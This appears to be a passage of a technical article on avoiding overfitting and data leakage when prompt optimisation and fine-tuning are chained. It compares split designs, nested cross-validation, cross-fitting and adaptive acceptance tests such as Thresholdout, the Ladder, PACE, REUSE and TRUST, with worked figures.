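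Statisticians face the same problem when one step of an analysis produces an estimate that the next step needs. *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022) calls using the same data for both steps "double-dipping". *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) explains that splitting the data helps because, once the first sample is treated as fixed, the random errors in the second sample average out to zero, even if the first step's estimate is wrong.

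The best of 20 prompts will still score too high, because choosing the top scorer in the current stage partly rewards luck. But the margin calculated earlier now has to cover only those 20 prompts. With 200 new questions, it is 12.9 points, however many candidates the earlier stages compared. Scoring the one finished system on a last set of untouched questions removes the remaining selection effect.

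### How the separation fails

All this depends on the earlier stages having learned nothing about the new questions. Several common practices break that condition.

Reshuffling a single pool before each stage does not keep the stages' data separate. If the company drew 200 questions at random from a pool of 800, and later drew another 200 from the same pool, about 50 questions would appear in both groups. BetterTogether's original experiment had this kind of overlap.

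Training on paraphrases of the development questions would cause a similar problem. The company should split the questions first and generate new ones only from the training set. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), which generates game tasks for testing self-improving agents, creates its held-out tasks first and then rejects any new training task with an identical description, but that check would not catch paraphrases.

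Failure reports can also reveal held-out questions. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to revise an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model that does the work. After each round, the revising model receives the validation accuracy and learns which validation tasks its last edit fixed or broke, but it does not receive the tasks themselves. The researchers still warn that validation accuracy can overstate test accuracy. A report containing the failed questions and their answers would reveal far more.

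In *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a separate model compares each proposed edit with the failed training cases and sends the edit back if it contains their answers. This discourages memorisation, but an edit can fit particular cases without quoting them, so the check does not replace separate data.

Developers can undo the separation by using test data during development. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) reports a search that chose among 29 candidate prompts using 100 labelled examples from the test split. Rerunning the whole chain after a disappointing test score can gradually have the same effect. If five such runs produced equally good systems, the highest-scoring one would look about 3.7 points better than it was, under the same assumptions as before. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) state in *Model validation in machine learning* that a locked test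 set becomes development data if its result leads to a change in the model, and the developer then needs a new test set.

### A separate set for each stage

The most direct design gives every comparison its own questions:

1. Before any tuning, the company groups related questions, such as rewordings of one another, and keeps each group in a single set.
2. It stores the test set where the tuning software cannot read it.
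3. It reserves part of the development set for each stage that compares candidates.
4. When a new stage begins, it reruns the current best system on that stage's questions instead of relying on the old score.
5. At the end, it scores the finished system and the plain prompt once on the test set.

Wang, Ge and colleagues use a simpler version. They drew 110 training and 50 validation tasks from a collection of real programming problems published between January 2025 and February 2026, then tested on 108 tasks from the March 2026 release. In one comparison, the original harness solved 34.0% of the test tasks and the best evolved one solved 41.1%. All six rounds of each search used the same 50 validation tasks, so the design does not prevent overfitting between rounds. But in 15 of 18 runs, the harness with the best validation score did at least as well on the test tasks as the last one, so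 even a small reused validation set helped in choosing a harness.

Early experiments also need their own data, because developers use the results to design the main search. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for finding errors in clinical notes. They used 22 medical consultations for exploratory searches and 65 others for the main search. Their held-out results come from another 47, a set they fixed before the main search began.

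In DSPy, a developer can set this up with `optimizer_compile_args`, the optional BetterTogether argument mentioned earlier. Its settings belong to a tuning program's name, so in the default sequence "p -> w -> p" both prompt searches would receive the same questions. Giving the two searches different names avoids this:

```python
optimizer = BetterTogether(
    metric=metric,
    p1=GEPA(metric=metric, auto="medium"),
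    w=BootstrapFinetune(metric=metric),
    p2=GEPA(metric=metric, auto="medium"),
)
tuned = optimizer.compile(
    student,
    trainset=train_all,
    valset=dev_3,
    strategy="p1 -> w -> p2",
    optimizer_compile_args={
        "p1": {"trainset": train_1, "valset": dev_1},
        "w":  {"trainset": train_2},
        "p2": {"trainset": train_3, "valset": dev_2},
    },
)
```

The searches choose their prompts on `dev_1` and `dev_2`. BetterTogether then uses `dev_3` to choose among the original program and the results of the three steps. The test set does not appear in the code. The software doesn't check whether the lists overlap, so the developer has to do that.

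### When a gain disappears on separate tasks

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that earlier researchers searched for better harnesses using tests from the same benchmark tasks on which they reported results. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, they examined what happens to a reported gain when the search and the final evaluation use different tasks.

Their experiments used three models and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When the search could use the tests for all 89 tasks, the evolved harness raised the average single-attempt success rate from 67.6% to 69.7%. The original harness reached 82.0% when it made five attempts at each task and the tests were used to pick a successful one. Most of the benefit of the extra computing therefore came from retrying, which works only if the tests are available when the system is in use.

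They then divided the benchmark into 45 training tasks, 10 validation tasks and 34 test tasks. They used the training results as input to the search, the validation tasks to choose which harness to keep, and the test tasks to measure the outcome.

| Model | Original harness, test tasks | Evolved harness, test tasks | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% | 0.0 |
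| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% | −1.4 |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% | 0.0 |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the search is prone to severe overfitting, but their figures show only that they found no gain that carried over to new tasks. The gain on shared tasks was only 2.1 points. Each test figure averages two runs on 34 tasks, so one extra success adds about 1.5 points, and a real gain of a few points could easily go unnoticed. The validation set was so small that each task counted for ten points, so the search may have produced a better harness and failed to select it.

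Separate tasks matter less when a system has to succeed only on the task it is tuned for. In the same study, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness while playing each of 25 unfamiliar games raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5. The changes only had to help with those games. The appliance company needs changes that also help with new questions, because customers will ask things it has never seen.

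### A holdout frozen before tuning

Wahi describes a less demanding arrangement for prompt searches, which keeps the same held-out group for the whole run. The software runs the starting prompt on every case, then divides the cases into training and held-out groups with the same share of passes in each. The models that diagnose failures and write edits receive only training cases. After each round, the coordinating program receives the held-out pass rate but no details of the held-out failures. It issues a warning if the training score has risen but the held-out score hasn't.

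The contract-editing suite that Wahi used had 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones. Pass rates on the two sets rose by almost the same amount, but the held-out gain was only two cases. If two results changed and each was equally likely to improve or get worse, both would improve a quarter of the time. The other suites with a holdout had only four to eight held-out cases, so a single case changed the pass rate by 12 to 25 percentage points. Wahi uses no holdout for suites with fewer than 20 cases.

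The software reads the score on the held-out cases after every round, so those cases are not a sealed test set. This does little harm while the score serves only as a warning. If a developer stops a run or goes back to an earlier prompt because of that score, the held-out cases have become development data, and the final result has to be measured on other cases.

### Nested cross-validation

A company that cannot spare a large test set can let every question take a turn as test data. Nested cross-validation does this by repeating the whole chain:

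1. Divide all 1,000 questions into five groups of 200.
2. Put one group aside and run the entire chain on the other 800, starting from the plain prompt and the original weights. The chain makes its own division into training and development questions.
3. Score the finished system once on the group put aside.
4. Repeat this for each of the other groups, again from the beginning.
5. Average the five scores.

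The average uses all 1,000 questions, so its standard error is roughly 1.4 points, compared with 3.2 for a test set of 200. The five runs produce five different systems, so the average estimates how well the procedure works. The company would then run the chain once more on all the questions to build the system it releases, and use the average to estimate that system's accuracy.

Every choice that depends on the data has to be made inside each run. If the company picked a prompt using all 1,000 questions and repeated only the fine-tuning, the prompt would already fit the questions put aside. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the effect of choosing settings outside the runs. They simulated data sets with 40 samples and 6,000 random measurements, with no difference between the two classes, so no classifier could do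 better than 50% error. When they chose the settings by ordinary cross-validation, the best settings had an estimated error below 30% in 18.5% of data sets for one type of classifier and 38% for another. Nested cross-validation gave estimates very close to the error on new data.

The price is computing time. With Kₒ outer groups, Kᵢ inner groups and L candidate settings, Baygin and colleagues count the models to train as:

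Kₒ · (Kᵢ · L + 1)

Ten outer groups, five inner groups and 20 candidates require 1,010 models. The company's version takes less computation because each chain uses a single internal division, but it still needs five complete chains plus a sixth for the product. *BT-APE* (2026) tests a prompt optimiser on 90 combinations of data set, model and prompting method. It uses a single three-way split because nested cross-validation would have taken too much computation. According to Baygin and colleagues, nesting adds little if the developer has a large enough test set and uses it only once.

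### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting also rotates the data, but a developer can apply it to a single step. Each example is scored only by a system that was built without it. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) explains that cross-fitting is attractive because every observation can contribute to both steps of an analysis.

The company could use cross-fitting to produce its fine-tuning traces:

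1. Divide the 600 training questions into halves, A and B.
2. Run one prompt search using only A, and another using only B.
3. Use the prompt from A to answer the questions in B, and the prompt from B to answer those in A.
4. Filter the traces and combine them into one training file.

All 600 questions still supply traces. No trace can copy its answer from a demo or stored note about the same question, as happened in the search that saved the name of the Lady Gaga remix. But the combined file includes both halves, so the company needs other questions to score a model trained on it. To cross-fit the scoring as well, the company would have to fine-tune a separate model on each half and score each on the other half.

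The practical benefit is uncertain. *PAVE* (2026), a method for training robot-control systems, uses learned critics to rate recorded attempts at a task. The final system scored 87.0 on one benchmark with two critics, each rating only attempts it had not trained on, and 84.8 with a single critic that rated its own training data. With five critics, it scored 84.7. It scored 84.1 when the two critics together received only as much training as the single one, so the improvement may have come from the extra training.

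Using cross-fitted scores to choose the best option brings selection bias back. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) trains a classifier in five rotations, so that each of 400 prompts gets a score from a version that was not trained on it. It then chooses a cut-off using all 400 scores and reports accuracy on the same prompts. The paper acknowledges that this makes the accuracy slightly optimistic.

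### New questions for every round

In the strictest design, the company collects new questions each time it compares candidates. After each round, the questions can move into the training set, provided they are never used for scoring again. Ten rounds with 200 questions each would require 2,000 reference answers, so this design suits a product that already has a steady supply of labelled cases.

Researchers can take the same approach with public benchmarks that keep adding tasks. Wang, Ge and colleagues retested their harnesses on 107 tasks from July 2026, most of them in programming languages the search had not used. Their best harness solved 37.7%, compared with 29.3% for the strongest competing method. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) introduces a second group of tasks after a first round of optimisation, and finds that GEPA's strong gains on the first group carried over weakly or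 became losses.

The company still has to run the current system and its challengers on the same set, because new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones.

### Which leaks each design blocks

The table shows whether each design protects the new score from four sources of error.

| Design | An earlier stage read or trained on the questions | An earlier choice suited them by luck | Luck in the latest choice | Reruns after seeing the result |
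|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffling one pool | No | No | No | No |
| A set per stage and a sealed test set | Yes | Yes | Only in the test score | No |
| Nested cross-validation | Yes, in the outer score | Yes, in the outer score | Yes, in the outer score | No |
| Cross-fitting | Yes | Only if each part repeats the earlier choices | No | No |
| New questions every round | Yes | Yes | Only after another new set rescores the winner | Only if each rerun gets a new test set |

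A "yes" assumes that paraphrases stay on the same side of the split and that the optimiser receives no reports about questions reserved for later. None of these designs reveals a shared quirk such as "min" when all the questions come from the same source. Detecting one requires a different kind of split or a second grader.

### What smaller sets cost

Dividing the development set makes every comparison noisier. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a system that is 70% accurate, this is 3.2 points with 200 questions and 5.6 points with 67. The other rows below assume, as before, that two prompts give different results on 20% of questions.

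| | One set of 200 | Three sets of about 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of a 70% accuracy | 3.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Standard error of the difference between two prompts | 3.2 points | 5.5 points |
| Expected lucky gain for the best of 20 equal prompts | 5.9 points | 10.2 points |
| Chance that the worse of two prompts wins, if it is 3 points worse | 17% | 29% |

The company would need 600 development questions to give each of three stages the precision that one stage gets from 200. Splitting a smaller set between the stages would still prevent chance results in one stage from carrying over to the next, but each stage's own results would depend more on chance.

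In the earlier example of a lucky incumbent, the new prompt was truly three points better, but the incumbent had a four-point advantage on the old questions only. On the 200 old questions, the new prompt would trail by one point on average and win about 38% of the time. On 67 new questions, it would lead by three points on average and win about 71% of the time. If the incumbent's false advantage were only one point, the new prompt would win about 74% of the time on the old questions, so reusing them would be slightly better. The two options are about equal when the false advantage is 1.3 points. Based on these rough figures, separate data seems worth the smaller samples when an earlier stage could have gained more than a point or two from the questions by luck.

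### Which stages can share

Fine-tuning and later comparisons should never use the same questions. In the earlier calculation, training on traces from the development questions raised the development score by ten points without improving the system. The company would lose far less by using a smaller set.

The first prompt search and checkpoint selection can usually share validation questions. All the checkpoints are trained on traces generated with the same winning prompt, so any advantage that prompt has on those questions should raise the checkpoints' scores by similar amounts and leave their order mostly unchanged. Reusing the questions for the second prompt search is riskier, because it compares the current prompt, which may fit them, with rewrites that may not, so that search should have its own questions.

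The company could therefore divide its development set into two groups of 100 instead of three groups of 67. In the example above, this would raise the better prompt's chance of winning from 71% to 75%. The company could also move 200 questions from training to development, which would allow two groups of 200, but at its starting accuracy this would leave about 280 usable traces for fine-tuning instead of 420.

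Prompt search and fine-tuning can share training questions, since neither uses them to report a result. The company should leave out fine-tuning traces for questions that appear as demos in the prompt, or use cross-fitting. The second prompt search should also include some questions that the model hasn't trained on. Otherwise the model may answer from memory, hiding the failures needed to improve the prompt.

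If labels are still too scarce, the company can drop a stage. The second prompt search is a reasonable one to drop, since it slightly lowered test accuracy for all three models on grade-school maths in the original BetterTogether experiment. The first search could then use its development questions, and the test set would remain untouched.

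## Reusing one set while limiting what it reveals

When the company has no spare questions left, it can keep using the same development set but give the search less information about the results. The search can adapt to the set only through the feedback it receives. If that feedback is a few yes-or-no answers instead of hundreds of exact scores, the search has far fewer possible outcomes, so the description-length bound is tighter.

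### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for an analyst who can study the training set freely but can reach the held-out set only through a program. The program works as follows:

1. The developer sets a threshold, such as four points, and a budget that limits how often the program may reveal a held-out score.
2. For each prompt or model, the program computes one score on the training set and one on the held-out set.
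3. It adds random noise to the threshold and checks whether the two scores differ by more than the result.
4. If they don't, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
5. If they do, it returns the held-out score with noise added and takes one from the budget.
6. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise makes each answer almost equally likely whether or not any one example is in the held-out set, a property called differential privacy. The analyst can therefore learn almost nothing about individual examples, and so can't fit them. With n held-out examples, the program can in theory answer a number of queries exponential in n, as long as the analyst overfits no more than roughly n² times.

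The constants in the proof, however, require about 1.4 million held-out examples for 100 queries, a tolerance of ten points, a 5% failure probability and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these settings for direct use, and their own experiment added much less noise.

That experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label. The analyst picked the 500 measurements that best matched the labels in the training set, keeping only those that correlated with the labels in the same direction in the held-out set, and combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy on an ordinary held-out set was over 63%, although it was no better than chance. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of the true accuracy. In a second test, where 20 measurements were related to the label,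 the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

The appliance company would have two problems with this method. With 600 training and 200 development questions, sampling alone makes the two scores of a 70% accurate prompt differ by more than four points about 28% of the time, so ordinary noise would use up the budget. A fine-tuned model that remembers its training traces also scores much higher on the training questions than on new ones, so almost every checkpoint would use one unit of budget. The proof still holds if any other estimate replaces the training score, so the company could use a score from training questions kept out of fine-tuning.

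### The Ladder

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, needs no noise. The organiser chooses a step size. If a new submission beats the best score so far by more than one step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it still shows the old best score. Most of the 200 coin-toss answer sheets would get that old score, so the person who wrote them couldn't tell which ones to reverse.

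The proof relies on counting the possible leaderboard histories. Each improvement is at least one step, and no score can exceed 100%, so a five-point step allows only about 20 improvements. A list of when the improvements happened and what the leaderboard showed each time is enough to reconstruct everything the entrant learned.

The Ladder guarantees only that the best score so far is roughly right, with no guarantee for submissions that failed to beat it. This weaker guarantee lets it avoid the result that no efficient method can accurately answer too many adaptive queries. Its worst-case error shrinks with the cube root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduced this to between five and six times with a randomised version, compared with four times for a single fixed prompt.

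For 200 questions, 20 prompts and a five-point step, the original theorem allows an error of about 70 points, and no other step size brings it below 50. Blum and Hardt also give a version that needs no step size and releases a score only when the improvement is statistically significant. On submissions from a real Kaggle competition, this version produced a leaderboard very close to Kaggle's own. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the test mainly shows that the Ladder does not distort the rankings when there is little overfitting to prevent.

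### One bit per attempt

Bertran and colleagues reduced the feedback further with a version of the Ladder that returns only whether each new model beat the best so far. The one-bit agents that did at least as well on test data as agents given full scores used this version.

The search's whole view of the development set is then a string of yeses and noes. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. If the search may make T attempts, the number of possible strings up to the j-th improvement is at most the number of ways to place the other j − 1 improvements among the remaining T − 1 attempts. Calling that number N, the margin for the model that made the j-th improvement is:

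margin = √(ln(2N/δⱼ) / (2n))

Here δⱼ is the share of the total failure probability assigned to that improvement. The margins hold for all the improvements at once. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 attempts and seven improvements, with 5,000 examples and a 5% failure probability. Dividing that 5% equally among the seven improvements reproduces their published figures of 2.4 points for the first and 4.7 for the last. The same calculation for the company's 200 questions gives:

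| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin with 5,000 examples (points) | Margin with 200 examples (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| Third | 1,176 | 3.6 | 17.8 |
| Fifth | 211,876 | 4.2 | 21.2 |
| Seventh | 13,983,816 | 4.7 | 23.5 |

If the company's seventh winner scored 76%, the guarantee would only be that its true accuracy is above about 52%, well below the starting prompt's 70%. A sharper formula that Bertran and colleagues use for classification can nearly halve the margin when accuracy is far from 50%, but here it would only reduce the margin from 23.5 points to just under 23. A five-point margin would require about 4,400 questions.

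The real error is usually much smaller. Limiting feedback to one bit is still sensible, but at the sizes common in prompt search it gives almost no useful guarantee about the final score.

### Betting on each change

The one-bit Ladder accepts any model that scores higher, even by one question, so it can accept changes that don't help. A statistical acceptance test requires stronger evidence before a new model replaces the current one.

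*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats each decision as a series of bets. The test runs the current prompt and the new one on the same examples and ignores those where both are right or both are wrong. It starts with one unit of money and, on each remaining example, bets half of what it has on the new prompt being right. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The test accepts the new prompt as soon as the total reaches 20.

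If the new prompt is no better, these bets are fair at best, so the expected total never exceeds one. By Ville's inequality, the total then has at most a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds no matter when the test stops, so the company can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough and skip the remaining questions.

In the example with 40 disagreements, a prompt needs 28 wins, a gain of eight points, to finish with 20 units. The typical lucky winner among 20 equal prompts, with 26 wins and 14 losses, would finish with only 2.3 units. It would pass only if its wins came early.

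ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models, using 40 development examples and a separate audit set of 120. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was known to be a large improvement. A greedy rule, which keeps any change that raises the score, accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain on the audit set. PACE accepted only the real improvement, but a simpler paired test with a fixed number of examples did equally well because the improvement was so large. When ZayxShawn made the harmful instruction milder, PACE gained 14 points and the greedy rule gained 18.

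The difference was greater when the model's answers were random and no large improvement was available. The greedy rule then accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and on some models nearly all of them were useless. The most fragile model lost 4.9 points under this rule. PACE accepted almost no changes and stayed at the starting level.

ZayxShawn states that the 5% limit applies to each decision separately, so a run that tests 200 worthless prompts could accept up to ten of them on average. The proof also assumes that each disagreement is a fair coin toss for a worthless prompt, which may be false if earlier results on the same examples shaped that prompt. ZayxShawn leaves this question to experiment.

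### REUSE

Sun and colleagues developed REUSE to account for selection within a round, repeated testing and adaptive dependence together. It guarantees that, with 95% probability, every change it accepts over the whole run is a real improvement on the distribution the data came from.

Each round works as follows:

1. The search proposes K candidates, using its own development data and the earlier accept-or-reject decisions.
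2. The software runs each candidate and the current system on the same reserved evaluation set, and counts the candidate's wins and losses.
3. A sign test gives the probability that a fair coin would produce at least that many wins in the same number of disagreements.
4. A candidate passes if this probability is below a limit that depends on the history of the run.
5. If several candidates pass, the one with the largest gain replaces the current system.
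6. The search learns only which candidate won, or that none did. It never sees a score or an individual result.

The guarantee depends on step 6. If the search receives only the decisions from the evaluation set, someone who knew those decisions could rerun it and get the same candidates without seeing the set. So for any given sequence of decisions, the next candidates don't depend on the evaluation questions, and the sign test is valid for them. The remaining task is to correct for the number of possible sequences.

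Suppose REUSE has accepted p changes before round t. Those changes could have come in any p of the t − 1 earlier rounds, and any of the K candidates could have won each time. The error allowance for each candidate is:

allowance = α · wₜ · vₚ / (C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1))

α is the total error probability, usually 5%. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds from t − 1. K^p counts the possible winners in those rounds, and one more factor of K covers the current candidates. The weights wₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)) and vₚ = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) each sum to one over all rounds and all numbers of accepted changes, so the run can continue indefinitely without exceeding the total.

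REUSE uses half of each allowance for the sign test and the other half to calculate a lower limit on the size of the improvement. It adds these limits to give a guaranteed minimum for the total gain. REUSE doesn't pass this figure to the search either.

The next table shows how many of 40 disagreements a candidate would have to win on the company's 200 questions. In the last column, the company first picks one candidate per round using other data, so K is 1.

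| Point in the search | Bonferroni for 200 tests | REUSE, 20 candidates per round | REUSE, one candidate per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 32 wins (12 points) | 32 wins (12 points) | 29 wins (9 points) |
| Tenth round, nothing accepted yet | 32 wins (12 points) | 34 wins (14 points) | 32 wins (12 points) |
| Tenth round, one change accepted | 32 wins (12 points) | 37 wins (17 points) | 34 wins (14 points) |
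| Tenth round, two changes accepted | 32 wins (12 points) | 39 wins (19 points) | 36 wins (16 points) |

Few prompt changes improve a system by 12 to 19 points, so REUSE would reject nearly every change the company proposed. With ten times as many questions, the required gains would be about a third as large.

Sun and colleagues show why the requirement needs to rise. They describe a search that sees only the acceptance decisions and still defeats a test whose requirement rises too slowly. The search submits many small changes, some of which pass partly because they happen to suit the evaluation set. It then combines the lucky parts of those changes into one candidate, which also passes despite having no real advantage. The method is the same as in the majority vote over coin-toss sheets, but it uses acceptance decisions instead of scores. The proof covers one class of tests, and an ordinary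 search would have no reason to behave this way.

### What REUSE gained in practice

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a data set about forest types. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a conventional classifier. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and measured real improvement on 50,000 separate examples. They counted a promotion (an accepted change) as false if it brought no improvement on those examples.

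Each cell gives the result with 2,000 evaluation examples, followed by the result with 10,000.

| Acceptance rule | Final gain (points) | Promotions in 30 runs | False promotions | Optimism gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 7.04 / 7.19 | 390 / 426 | 75 / 71 | 0.43 / 0.15 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 / 7.23 | 193 / 243 | 4 / 3 | 0.31 / 0.10 |
| Bonferroni | 2.35 / 6.90 | 38 / 194 | 0 / 0 | 0.21 / 0.10 |
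| REUSE | 7.02 / 7.19 | 97 / 177 | 0 / 0 | 0.05 / 0.06 |

REUSE eliminated the false promotions, but its final systems were no better than the greedy rule's. Nearly a fifth of the greedy rule's promotions were false, but each lost less than one point, and later improvements made up for them. The greedy rule's optimism gap was under half a point after 200 rounds. REUSE would have been very useful here to a developer who needs to know that each change helped, for example because each one requires a costly release, but of no use to one who only wants a good final system.

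Most of REUSE's advantage over Bonferroni at 2,000 examples seems to come from screening. REUSE first screened its candidates on 20,000 separate development examples, which the appliance company doesn't have to spare, and sent only promising ones to the evaluation set. In a follow-up with ten seeds, it made about four tests on the evaluation set per run. The Bonferroni rule tested up to 1,600 candidates there directly and had to correct for all of them. When Sun and colleagues ran a version of REUSE that used the evaluation set in every round, it made only about one promotion per run with 2,000 examples, compared with 1.3 for Bonferroni.

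The guaranteed minimum was also far below the real gain. With 2,000 examples, adding up the lower limits for each promotion gave a minimum of 0.92 points on average, while the real gain was 7.02. Comparing the final system directly with the original raised the minimum to 3.10 points, because this requires only one margin of error.

### TRUST

Gao and colleagues chose a looser standard. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that do serious harm. In their experiments, serious harm meant a loss of at least ten points, and the limit was 30%.

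For each candidate, TRUST takes these steps:

1. It sets an error level for the round. By default, each of the 30 rounds starts with an equal share of the 30% budget, or 1%. TRUST multiplies this share by one more than the number of changes accepted so far. A language model that reads the history can raise or lower the level for a particular candidate.
2. It draws validation tasks in random order and scores the candidate and the current system on each.
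3. It updates a betting total, much as PACE does. But the bets test whether the candidate is at least ten points worse, so a candidate can pass without showing that it is better.
4. For tasks that earlier rounds have already used, it demands a slightly better result, to allow for reuse.
5. It accepts the candidate once the total reaches one divided by the error level. At a level of 1%, that means 100.

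TRUST limits the share of accepted changes that are mistakes. Accepting a change therefore makes the next acceptance easier, because one mistake matters less among ten accepted changes than among two. Under REUSE, each acceptance makes the next one harder, because the method limits the chance of making any mistake at all.

In TRUST's default settings, the correction in step 4 assumes that reuse makes a seriously harmful candidate look at most two points better than it is. If this allowance is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating the right allowance from data. They suggest that it depends on what the search is given, because a few failed tasks and a summary of common errors reveal different things about the validation set.

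They tested TRUST with two language models on HotpotQA, the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP and the programming benchmark APPS. Each run had 30 rounds and 200 validation examples, and a separate set of 300 examples measured the results. The averages over the six combinations were:

| Acceptance rule | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% |
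| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| SGM, Hoeffding version | 2.8 | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

The fall from 45.6% to 2.8% counts every accepted change that brought no improvement, a stricter standard than TRUST guarantees. The guarantee alone would permit a run in which three accepted changes each lost six points, because none of those losses reaches ten points. Nothing like that happened in these experiments, where the largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points for TRUST and 5.0 for the greedy rule.

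TRUST's average gain was 1.2 points above the greedy rule's, and the greedy rule finished ahead in two of the six combinations. PACE made even fewer mistakes than TRUST but gained less in all six. The useful changes here were very large, which helps explain how any of these tests could accept them on 200 examples. The tests would probably reject a new prompt more often if it improved results by only three or four points.

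### What Bonferroni can do instead

The Bonferroni correction needs only a division, and it made no false promotions on Covertype. With 10,000 examples, its final gain was 0.29 points below that of REUSE, a difference of less than two standard errors. SGM, which also limits the chance of any mistake across all rounds, did much worse in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Its Hoeffding version accepted three changes across all 30 runs, and another version accepted none. A strict correction can therefore work well with 10,000 examples but accept almost no changes with 200.

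An ordinary Bonferroni correction also doesn't account for adaptive dependence. If there are only a few decisions, the company can fix this by counting every possible comparison. Suppose it uses the development set for three yes-or-no decisions: whether to keep the new prompt, whether to keep the fine-tuned model, and whether to keep the second new prompt. The first decision involves one possible comparison. The second could involve either of two, depending on the first answer, and the third could involve any of four, for a total of seven possible comparisons.

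Dividing 5% by seven gives a limit of about 0.7%. With 40 disagreements, a candidate would then need 29 wins, a gain of nine points. The ordinary correction for three tests would require 28 wins, a gain of eight points. Allowing for adaptivity raises the required gain by only one point here because there are so few decisions. The company would still have to develop each candidate on other data and reveal nothing except the three answers.

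### Using these methods in the chain

A single budget can cover the whole chain, because these tests can compare any two systems, whether they differ in prompts, weights or code. The company should not start a new budget when it moves from prompt search to fine-tuning, since the earlier decisions still influence the fine-tuning. If it compares 11 checkpoints on the guarded set, it has to count them as 11 candidates.

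Standard prompt optimisers such as GEPA and MIPROv2 don't fit these rules without an extra data set, because they need scores to choose what to try next. The company would have to give them a separate validation set, perhaps taken from its 600 training questions, and use the guarded set only to evaluate the prompts they return.

The guarantees fail completely if the guarded questions also supply training traces, because a model can then pass the test by memorising answers, without any real improvement. In the earlier example, fine-tuning made the model repeat the 140 development answers that had passed the filter and improved nothing else. Compared with the original model on the same 200 questions, the tuned model would win 30 of 40 disagreements on average, enough to pass PACE and the three-decision correction. If the company had sampled ten answers per question and the model had memorised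 every correct one, it would win nearly all 40, enough to meet the strictest requirement in the REUSE table.

The same failure can happen through the prompt if a demo comes from a guarded question, or if a rewriting model reads a guarded question that the system got wrong. It also happens when an employee looks through the system's errors on these questions and suggests a fix.

REUSE also requires that the evaluation set played no part in producing the starting system. If the company picks its first prompt by development score and then switches to REUSE, the guarantee doesn't hold. The questions also need to be independent of each other. Five rewordings of the descaling question would count as five wins but provide little more evidence than one.

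Even when the company meets all these conditions, the methods certify only that the metric improves. With enough questions, REUSE would correctly accept the prompt that lists three possible answers, because that prompt does raise the pass rate on new questions from the same staff.
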